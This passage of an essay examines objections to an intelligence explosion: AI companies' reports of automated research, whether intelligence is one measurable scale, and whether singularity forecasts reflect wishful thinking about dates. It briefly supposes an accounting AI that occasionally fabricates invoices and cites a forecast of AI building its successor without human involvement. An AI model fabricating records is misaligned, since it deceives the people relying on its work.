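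Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop that runs through the economy. Better AI brings in money to buy more chips, which are used to produce better AI. This loop is closer to Hanson's idea of growth, and a company's revenue can drive it without any change in the wider economy. There was little sign of the new era Hanson predicted. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

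### What the AI companies report

The companies that build AI have the best data on how much it speeds up their research, but outsiders can check very little of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers at first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and later had agents that could write entire files. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

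These figures show how much the companies use AI, but they don't show how much faster the research goes. Spending would rise with use even if the agents achieved little. Lines of code are also a weak measure of progress. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but an agent may write a long program where a person would have written a short one.

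In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own research. By this measure Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Both results can be true. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude had done that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, the research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast.

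## Whether intelligence is one measurable quantity

Every model of an intelligence explosion represents a machine's ability as a single number that can double. One objection at the time was that no such number exists. Minds remember, calculate, plan, recognise faces and judge other people's moods, and one mind can be better than another at some of these and worse at the rest. A program that plays perfect chess but cannot read is neither more nor less intelligent than a child who reads but plays badly. If most comparisons are like this, "smarter than a human" and "intelligence explosion" have no clear meaning.

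Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Such a machine ranks above people however much weight anyone gives to each activity, so the objection doesn't make his definition meaningless. It still raises the question of whether anybody could build a machine that is better at everything, and it leaves no obvious way to rank one that is better at ninety-nine activities and worse at one.

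Sotala's list has two entries on this, "Intelligence is not linear" and "There is no such thing as a human-equivalent AI", which he answered together. He granted that there might never be an exactly human-equivalent AI, just as there is no bird-level flight, and that a calculator is already superintelligent if only the speed of multiplication counts. But he thought rough comparisons still work. No two adults have the same abilities, yet people speak of adult-level intelligence, and no manager would hire a calculator or a monkey to train it as an accountant. He used human-level intelligence to mean a mind that can learn and do roughly what people can, and superhuman intelligence to mean one that at least roughly matches people at everything and is considerably better at much of it.

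The accountant example has a clear answer because a calculator fails at nearly everything an accountant does apart from arithmetic. A program that drafted a company's accounts in a minute and covered the tax law of fifty countries, but occasionally fabricated an invoice, would be harder to classify. A manager might well use it for part of the work, but Sotala's definitions don't determine whether it is above or below the human level.

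He also doubted that the objection was right in principle, because Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formal scale. He named their early paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, as further reading.

### A score over all possible environments

Legg and Hutter gave a fuller account in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula turns each part of that sentence into mathematics:

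Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect reward. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right.
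- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer can simulate. There are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
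- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter chose to give simple ones more weight because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value, 58, would be marked wrong.

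Specialized programs score badly on this scale. Deep Blue earns a high reward in one environment, chess, and very little anywhere else. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1,000) to its score. *Universal Intelligence* argues that a very simple learning program would score higher than Deep Blue by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward, since that helps at least slightly in almost every environment. Sotala wanted this property because it explains why a calculator is not superintelligent overall.

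He concluded that the measure makes it possible to speak of intelligence below, equal to and above the human level. In practice it doesn't, because nobody knows where people fall on the scale. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given thing, so no one can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments. They were unsure how people would do in others, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They also wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well as a person.

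### How the weights decide the ranking

The weights cause a more serious problem. Suppose there are only two environments, with shortest programs of one bit and two bits, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B earns 0.3 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25 and 0.5 |
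|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

A is more intelligent with the first set of weights and B with the second, although neither agent has changed. The length of a program depends on its language, which mathematicians describe as the choice of a reference machine. On a different machine, the program for the first environment might be two bits long and the program for the second one bit, which would swap the weights.

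The choice of machine hardly matters for most uses of algorithmic complexity. A translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines changes any complexity by at most the translator's length. A difference of 20 bits is negligible for a file of a million bits. But the weights here are powers of two, so the same difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

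In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they hoped the effect would be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large it can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, any agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and any other scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. The machine only has to make the programs for every other environment about ten bits longer to produce this weighting.

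Leike and Hutter proved that even AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score near the bottom on another. Any program, even one that does nothing, scores near the top on some machine.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has a rule for telling which machines are natural. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rate each machine by how short a program other machines need to imitate it, but the calculation has no stable answer. So the measure does place every mind on a single scale, as Sotala said, but only after somebody has chosen a reference machine, and the scale depends on that choice.

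*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve letters of ordinary text. Describing medicine, law or chip design surely takes more than that, so two agents that differ only in those fields would have practically the same score.

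### Counting outcomes instead of environments

In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a different measure on *Overcoming Bias*, which he called optimization power. List all the outcomes that could have happened, and rank them by how well they serve the system's goals. Then find the share of them that are at least as good as the one the system achieved:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

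A system that reaches the best of 1,024 possible outcomes has 10 bits of optimization power, and one that reaches the best of a million has about 20. Opening a four-digit lock with a single correct combination takes 13.3 bits. This measure doesn't depend on how the system works, so it applies to natural selection as well as to people and machines.

It does assume that the observer knows the system's goals. These are easy to identify for a chess program but not for a person, and an observer who infers them from the results can make anything look highly intelligent, even a stone, by assuming that its goal is to stay where it is.

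The observer must also decide which outcomes were possible and how to count them. If a thermostat keeps a room within a range of one degree, and the room could otherwise have had any temperature in a range of 32 degrees, the thermostat achieves 5 bits. If the observer counts a range of 1,024 degrees as possible, the same thermostat achieves 10 bits. This choice is no better justified than the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, which plays the same role.

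The formula also does not account for effort. Anyone who makes 1,024 random attempts and keeps the best will usually end up near the best thousandth of all outcomes, without any intelligence. In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and described intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. But a machine that achieves 10 bits at chess and 3 in medicine gets a single score only if someone decides how much each domain counts, so the problem of weights remains.

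Optimization power is still useful for comparing two systems that pursue the same goal in the same situation, though it doesn't yield a general ranking of minds. Many practical questions are comparisons of this kind, such as which of two programs designs the faster chip.

### Specialists against generalists

Other critics doubted that general intelligence exists. In 2011 the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued on his blog that a modern economy depends on extreme specialisation, and that computers had specialised too. Machines took over arithmetic, then logic, accounting formulas, linear algebra and typesetting. Each of these had its own period of very fast growth, but intelligence in general did not. Szabo predicted that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialised machines would easily outcompete it in the market.

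The first half of his argument described the record accurately, but the prediction has done less well. A single language model of the 2020s can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which used to need separate software. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold remain better at their own tasks, and a pocket calculator multiplies with far less energy than any language model. But a general system can use specialised ones, as an accountant uses a calculator, so the two don't have to compete.

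Kevin Kelly made the fullest case against a single scale in 2017, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He thought people imagine intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a mouse at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end and a superhuman AI beyond that. He compared this to the old belief that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a horse and an octopus, and said science had no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

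He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, but the animal examples show only that many pairs of minds have no clear order. A gorilla and a cockroach can be ranked, because the gorilla is better at learning almost anything an experimenter can test. Few people would need to know exactly how each ability is weighted to agree that the gorilla is smarter.

Kelly's engineering argument applies more directly to Good. He argued that designers can't optimize every dimension at once, so a machine that does every task will do each one worse than a machine built for that task. He pointed out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

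Trade-offs of this kind apply when resources are fixed. A generalist should lose to a specialist with the same resources, but it doesn't necessarily lose to a person. The largest AI computers use more than ten million times as much power as a brain, so a machine could waste most of that power on being general and still have more than a brain does for each task. The comparison with industrial machines also has a weakness, because one computer can store thousands of programs and switch between them in an instant, whereas nobody can combine a crane and a sewing machine into a good version of both.

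The Technium also reports that Kelly looked for evidence that AI was getting exponentially smarter. The experts he asked all said that nobody had a metric for intelligence, and that progress did not look exponential anyway. Kurzweil wrote to him that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion.

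His two claims conflict. If there is no scale for intelligence, no one can say whether it is growing exponentially. Kurzweil's levels are as ambiguous as Elo points, because steady progress through them could still mean exponential growth in useful work.

### Whether any mind is general

Also in 2017, François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argued that a human mind is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's mind is specialised in being an octopus.

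Three coin tosses illustrate the theorem. They have eight possible outcomes, and if all eight are equally likely, the third toss after two heads is as likely to be heads as tails. Someone who always predicts that the pattern will continue is right half the time, and so is someone who always predicts that it will break. Past tosses contain no information about later ones, so nobody can use them to learn to predict better.

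Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world isn't like this. It has regularities, and some methods find more of them than others. He compared several ways of predicting coin tosses. The least general always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others. A rule that goes back to the eighteenth century is more flexible. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this probability of being heads:

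(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule gives the probability of heads as 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and as about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a few hundred tosses, it predicts a coin that lands heads 73% of the time almost as well as the method designed for that coin, and it can also learn to predict one that lands heads 7% of the time.

A person is more general still. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate for heads settles at one third, whereas a person notices the pattern and soon predicts every toss. Solomonoff induction is the most general method, ideal but unusable, which compares every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simple ones.

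This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, and unlike the formal measures, it gives an order that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of weights. But the order is this clear only because each method does nearly as well as the one before it where that one succeeds, and much better elsewhere. People and language models can't be ordered this way, since each is far better than the other at something.

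Chollet also doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied that people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, though their ancestors did neither, and that they have walked on the Moon, which an octopus can't do. Both points can be true, because a human brain comes with assumptions about having hands and a movable head but can also learn to control things that have neither.

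### Uneven machines

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, continued the dispute in the era of large language models. They define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter did, as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments, but they deny that anyone can turn this into a single number without making arbitrary choices. A system might score 3.56 under one model of intelligence and get a very different score under another that is about as plausible. Proofs about reference machines support their claim for Legg and Hutter's own formula.

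They use "strange intelligence" to mean a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that doesn't match the human pattern. They expect AI systems to stay strange because these systems are built so differently from brains. On this view, machines will probably never outperform people at practically everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a change to a photograph that people can't see but that causes a network to mislabel it, even though the network labelled the original correctly. Some critics inferred that such networks don't understand what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the networks respond consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. They add that optical illusions fool people in ways that might look just as absurd to another kind of mind,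 and that nobody treats this as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

They conclude that sceptics can't prove a system is unintelligent by finding one ridiculous mistake, nor can enthusiasts prove it is generally intelligent from a high score on an IQ test. Those scores may be a fair guide to a person's other abilities, but that doesn't mean they are a fair guide to a machine's.

The results of 2026 at least partly fit the description. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but with the standard software it scored well short of perfect on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, all of which people can solve. With different software its score was nearly perfect, which suggests that any particular weakness may not be permanent.

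### Test scores that rise together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that a single scale loses less information when different abilities are more strongly correlated. Across language models the correlation is strong. Models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at programming, science questions and general knowledge.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses these numbers so that the following formula matches the recorded scores as closely as possible:

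score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and one far above it should score close to 100%. If mathematical and programming ability were unrelated, no single C could predict a model's results in both. One number does predict results reasonably well across many tests, which is evidence against the idea that machine abilities are unrelated skills.

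The correlation between language models' scores on different tests is weaker evidence that there is one underlying ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer language models have mostly had more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, which could improve many separate skills at once. The choice of tests also matters, because nearly all of them use text or pictures on a computer and hardly any require hands.

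Even a perfect correlation among machines would not put people on the same scale. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 55 | 50 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 95 | 90 | 8 |
| Person | 40 | 30 | 99 |

The three models rank in the same order on every test, so one number can rank them. The person ranks between the first two models in mathematics and programming but far above all three in folding laundry. Such a number can therefore give a fairly exact meaning to "more capable than last year's model", but not to "more capable than a person".

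### What an explosion needs

Chalmers concluded that the argument for an explosion can do without the notion of intelligence. He replaced it with two specific abilities, G and H, and needed three assumptions:

1. People can build a system with more of ability G than they have themselves.
2. A system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G.
3. A large enough increase in G always brings at least a small increase in H, some other ability that people care about.

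Unless something intervenes, G then grows far beyond the human level, and H grows with it. Chalmers suggested that G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If every generation of programs were 10% better at programming than the last, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. If H improved enough only after G had grown a thousandfold, that would take 73 generations.

Most of Kelly's points don't affect this version, because it doesn't depend on whether a squirrel is smarter than a horse or whether the machine is worse than a person at many things. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn, and this is close to what Chalmers means by G.

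The choice of scale still matters for the second assumption, as it does for chess ratings. If successive programs can handle tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, their ability doubles each time when measured in hours, but rises by a constant amount when measured in doublings. Chalmers acknowledges that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore requires a measure that fits what people ordinarily mean by far greater ability. Hours of work meet that requirement better than most measures, because employers pay for them. No definition can settle whether the gains would stay proportionate, since that depends on whether returns diminish.

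The objection remains strong against the third assumption. People who want to know whether a singularity will happen care about the ability to do science, make weapons, take over the world or bring about peace. Chalmers expected that most of these abilities would not amplify themselves, so they would grow explosively only if they correlated with something that did. Correlations found in people may not hold in machines. An excellent human programmer can usually also read a contract and plan a journey, but an excellent programming machine may not be able to.

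He offered two reasons why the assumption might hold anyway. First, the correlation need not exist in every possible mind, only in some type of system that people or machines can build. The benchmark scores suggest that language models are such a type for mathematics and programming, though they can't show whether the link would hold far beyond the human level. Second, G doesn't have to bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a program that is bad at folding laundry might design a robot that is good at it.

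Chalmers thought it not especially plausible that a better designer would be happier. He found it somewhat more plausible that such a designer could create happier systems, but it would still have to choose to do so.

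## Whether the singularity is a religious hope with a convenient date

Two of the objections in McCabe's catalogue concern the people who expect a singularity. One is that the singularity is just the Rapture, the moment when many American evangelicals believe Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven, in a form that appeals to atheists. The other is that people always seem to predict great changes for their own lifetimes. Together they amount to a charge of wishful thinking, namely that people expect a rescue in their lifetimes because they fear death.

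### The Rapture comparison

In his introduction to IEEE Spectrum's special report, Glenn Zorpette wrote that people in all ages have longed to escape death, and that many singularity enthusiasts now hoped to move their consciousness from one mechanical body to the next. Because a conscious computer 400 years from now would be no use to them, he argued, they predicted great advances "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". Horgan, who also doubted that neuroscience was ready for such a project, called the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision. He found the longing behind it understandable but wanted scientists to work on real problems such as poverty and climate change.

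*The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (First Things, 2011) argues that believers in both expect a specific moment and victory over death, and that both beliefs rest on faith, which the Letter to the Hebrews calls "the evidence of things not seen".

Some of these comparisons with religion are stronger than others. If faith means belief in something unseen, then every forecast is faith, including a forecast of tomorrow's eclipse. Good's argument does not depend on a specific moment. Victory over death does resemble a religious hope, but it belongs to Kurzweil's version of the singularity, and Zorpette admitted that other versions leave it out.

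Vinge's 1993 paper is hard to read as a promise of salvation. He named human extinction as a possible result and thought it might not be the most frightening one. He also wrote that he would sometimes feel more comfortable a thousand years away from these events instead of twenty. Religious accounts of the end of the world contain horrors too, but the Rapture spares believers, and Vinge didn't expect belief in the singularity to spare anyone.

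By 2010 journalists and friends were asking Vinge whether the singularity was a "Rapture of the Nerds". In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he answered that one of his routes to it, a network of tiny processors in everyday objects, is closer to animism, the belief that natural things have spirits. He concluded that there are religious analogies "in all directions". If so, finding a religious analogy tells us little about whether a forecast is right.

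McCabe replied that the singularity, unlike the Rapture, would be a technological event. It would happen only if ordinary people made it happen, under the ordinary laws of physics and without outside intervention. This is a good answer to the claim that the two beliefs have the same content. The difference also matters for testing them, because people can measure whether computer programs are improving but not whether the Rapture is approaching.

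But the objection was also about why people believe, which McCabe's reply does not address. People can believe in a physical process because they want it to be real. Alchemists looking for an elixir of life worked with ordinary substances such as mercury, and many still believed what they wished to.

### What a suspect motive can show

A forecaster's wish to live forever is a reason to distrust them, but it doesn't make the forecast false. In 1921 the parents of diabetic children had every reason to hope for a treatment soon, but their hopes had no bearing on whether insulin worked when doctors in Toronto first gave it to a patient in January 1922.

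Probability theory shows what a bad motive does to a forecast. Let F be the event that somebody predicts AI within thirty years. Then

odds after hearing F = odds before × P(F if AI is coming by then) / P(F if it is not)

Suppose an impartial expert would predict AI by a certain date 60% of the time if it were coming by then and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing the expert's prediction then triples the odds that AI is coming by that date. A forecaster who is desperate for it to be true might make the same prediction 90% of the time in either case. Because the two percentages are equal, hearing that forecaster's prediction doesn't change the odds.

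Wishful thinking can make a forecaster's word worthless, but that doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. It also doesn't affect whether the forecaster's arguments are sound. Anyone can check a claim about the price of computing without knowing what its author hopes for. Likewise, Zorpette's better objections, about careless extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience, would count against Kurzweil even if he had no wish to live forever.

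### The Maes-Garreau law

Kevin Kelly gave the suspicion about dates a name in his 2007 post *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues expected to download their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would soon work out how to do it, so they only had to stay alive until then. For a talk in 1993, Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted this, and compared the predicted dates with the years the forecasters would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

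Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. According to his law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly and an assistant collected predictions of the singularity themselves. In half the cases, the forecaster would live to see the predicted singularity, assuming everyone lives to 100.

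Half is not a majority, and the assumed lifespan is generous, since Kelly himself gave his generation about 80 years. The assumed lifespan can also determine whether a prediction counts. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so his date for the singularity falls within his lifetime if he lives to 100 but not if he lives to 80.

Kelly's law is also weaker than Maes's claim. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in 25 years satisfies the law simply by being young, but does not fit the pattern Maes described. Kelly also suggested an explanation that does not involve a fear of death. When the world changes fast, people find it hard to imagine life after their own deaths, so they expect whatever they can imagine to happen before then.

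McCabe answered the objection about lifetimes by saying that the singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years. This doesn't address the critics' claim that the predicted dates were probably too early. His reply in effect gives up the date, although the same catalogue says that AI seems likely in the near future. The date matters to anyone deciding whether to work on the goal now, because preparations for an event in the year 4000 could wait a few centuries.

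### Counting the forecasts

Counting forecasts could have settled the claim about dates, but in 2008 neither critics nor defenders had a large collection of them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for a machine with human-level abilities.

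Few of these predictions were for a single year, so Armstrong converted each one to a single date. He took the middle of any range, and he left the date unchanged if the forecaster had predicted something slightly below or above human level.

To test the Maes-Garreau law, Armstrong and Sotala kept the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of them, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In an earlier version of the analysis, described in Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala assumed that people live to 80 and used only one prediction per person. Six of those 37 predictions fell within five years of the expected death. Using 70 instead, as Maes had done, raises the number only to eight.

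Sotala also checked Kelly's weaker version. Of 65 predictions, 31 placed AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not.

Armstrong and Sotala did find that the dates clustered in another way, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) putting AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One explanation, which has nothing to do with death, is that a date about twenty years away is convenient for a researcher's career. It is close enough to make the work seem important, but too far off for anybody to prove the researcher wrong before that career ends.

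Part of the cluster may come from the method. If "within forty years" counts as a range, its midpoint is 20 years away, and the midpoints of "within thirty" and "within fifty" are 15 and 25 years away. Armstrong decided such cases one by one, so the size of this effect is unclear.

Armstrong and Sotala also made a serious mistake in concluding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

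In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into four groups by field, and Armstrong compared how far ahead each group predicted AI would arrive. The table shows the share of each group's predictions at two distances into the future.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
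| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. This may be because they knew more about it, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work.

AI Impacts had removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years from the collection, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a thirty-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a seventy-year-old in ten, and the correlation between age and the predicted wait would be close to −1. AI Impacts found −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation. A few extremely late dates could hide a modest effect in a sample this small, but not one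 as strong as Maes reported.

In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death. The law might therefore still hold for predictions of mind uploading or the singularity, where Maes and Kelly had looked for it, but nobody has tested this on a large sample.

AI Impacts did find signs of a different bias. When it compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, by around a decade. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publicize their predictions than people who expect little change. Public predictions would therefore make the field seem more optimistic than it was.

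### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates in 2026

Vinge predicted in March 1993 that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that the writer Charles Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts for making the same prediction for the previous thirty years. To avoid a moving deadline, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

| Prediction | Forecaster's age at the date | Position in October 2026 |
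|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence by 2023 | 78 | missed |
| Vinge: not before 2005 or after 2030 | 60 to 86 | four years left |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 81 | partly met |
| Kurzweil: singularity around 2045 | 97 | nineteen years left |

Vinge's thirty years ended in the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The model was far from superhuman and often failed at tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. Vinge, who died in 2024, had also given a wider range, which has not yet ended, and in 2010 he said he stood by it.

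In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil had bet that a computer would pass a harder version, in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours. His prediction has held up much better than most critics expected in 2008, though success in conversation doesn't show that a machine can do everything a person can.

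Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, report that volunteers judged the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book, with surprisingly good results. Kurzweil's own assessment of his record was very inaccurate, however, which is a reason to have others judge it. Success over about ten years is also weak support for a singularity date 46 years after the book.

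Two of the dates in the table, 2023 and 2029, fall close to their forecasters' eightieth birthdays. Critics who knew mainly the forecasts of Vinge and Kurzweil therefore had some reason to suspect a pattern, but it did not hold in the larger collection of forecasts.

### Forecasts of human-level AI in 2026

Experts still disagree by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute panel survey from that spring. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that human-level AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among people with a record of accurate forecasting. The institute also says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

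In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032 and a weaker kind in August 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute's panel considered a system that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could build its successor without being able to do all those jobs. Wording can affect forecasts even within one survey. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116, though a machine that can do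 every task can presumably do every job.

Brooks, who had described Maes's talk, published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he uses "not in my lifetime" for anything he expects only after 2049, when he would be 95. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, thought older people tended to expect progress later, whereas a fear of death should lead them to expect it sooner.

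The shortest forecasts can't be used to test the Maes-Garreau law, because most adults can expect to be alive in 2028 or 2032 whatever they hope for. Money is now a more obvious motive for such forecasts than hope. Clark's company gains if investors believe that AI will soon improve itself, so his word alone should count for less, but his reasons need checking like anyone else's.
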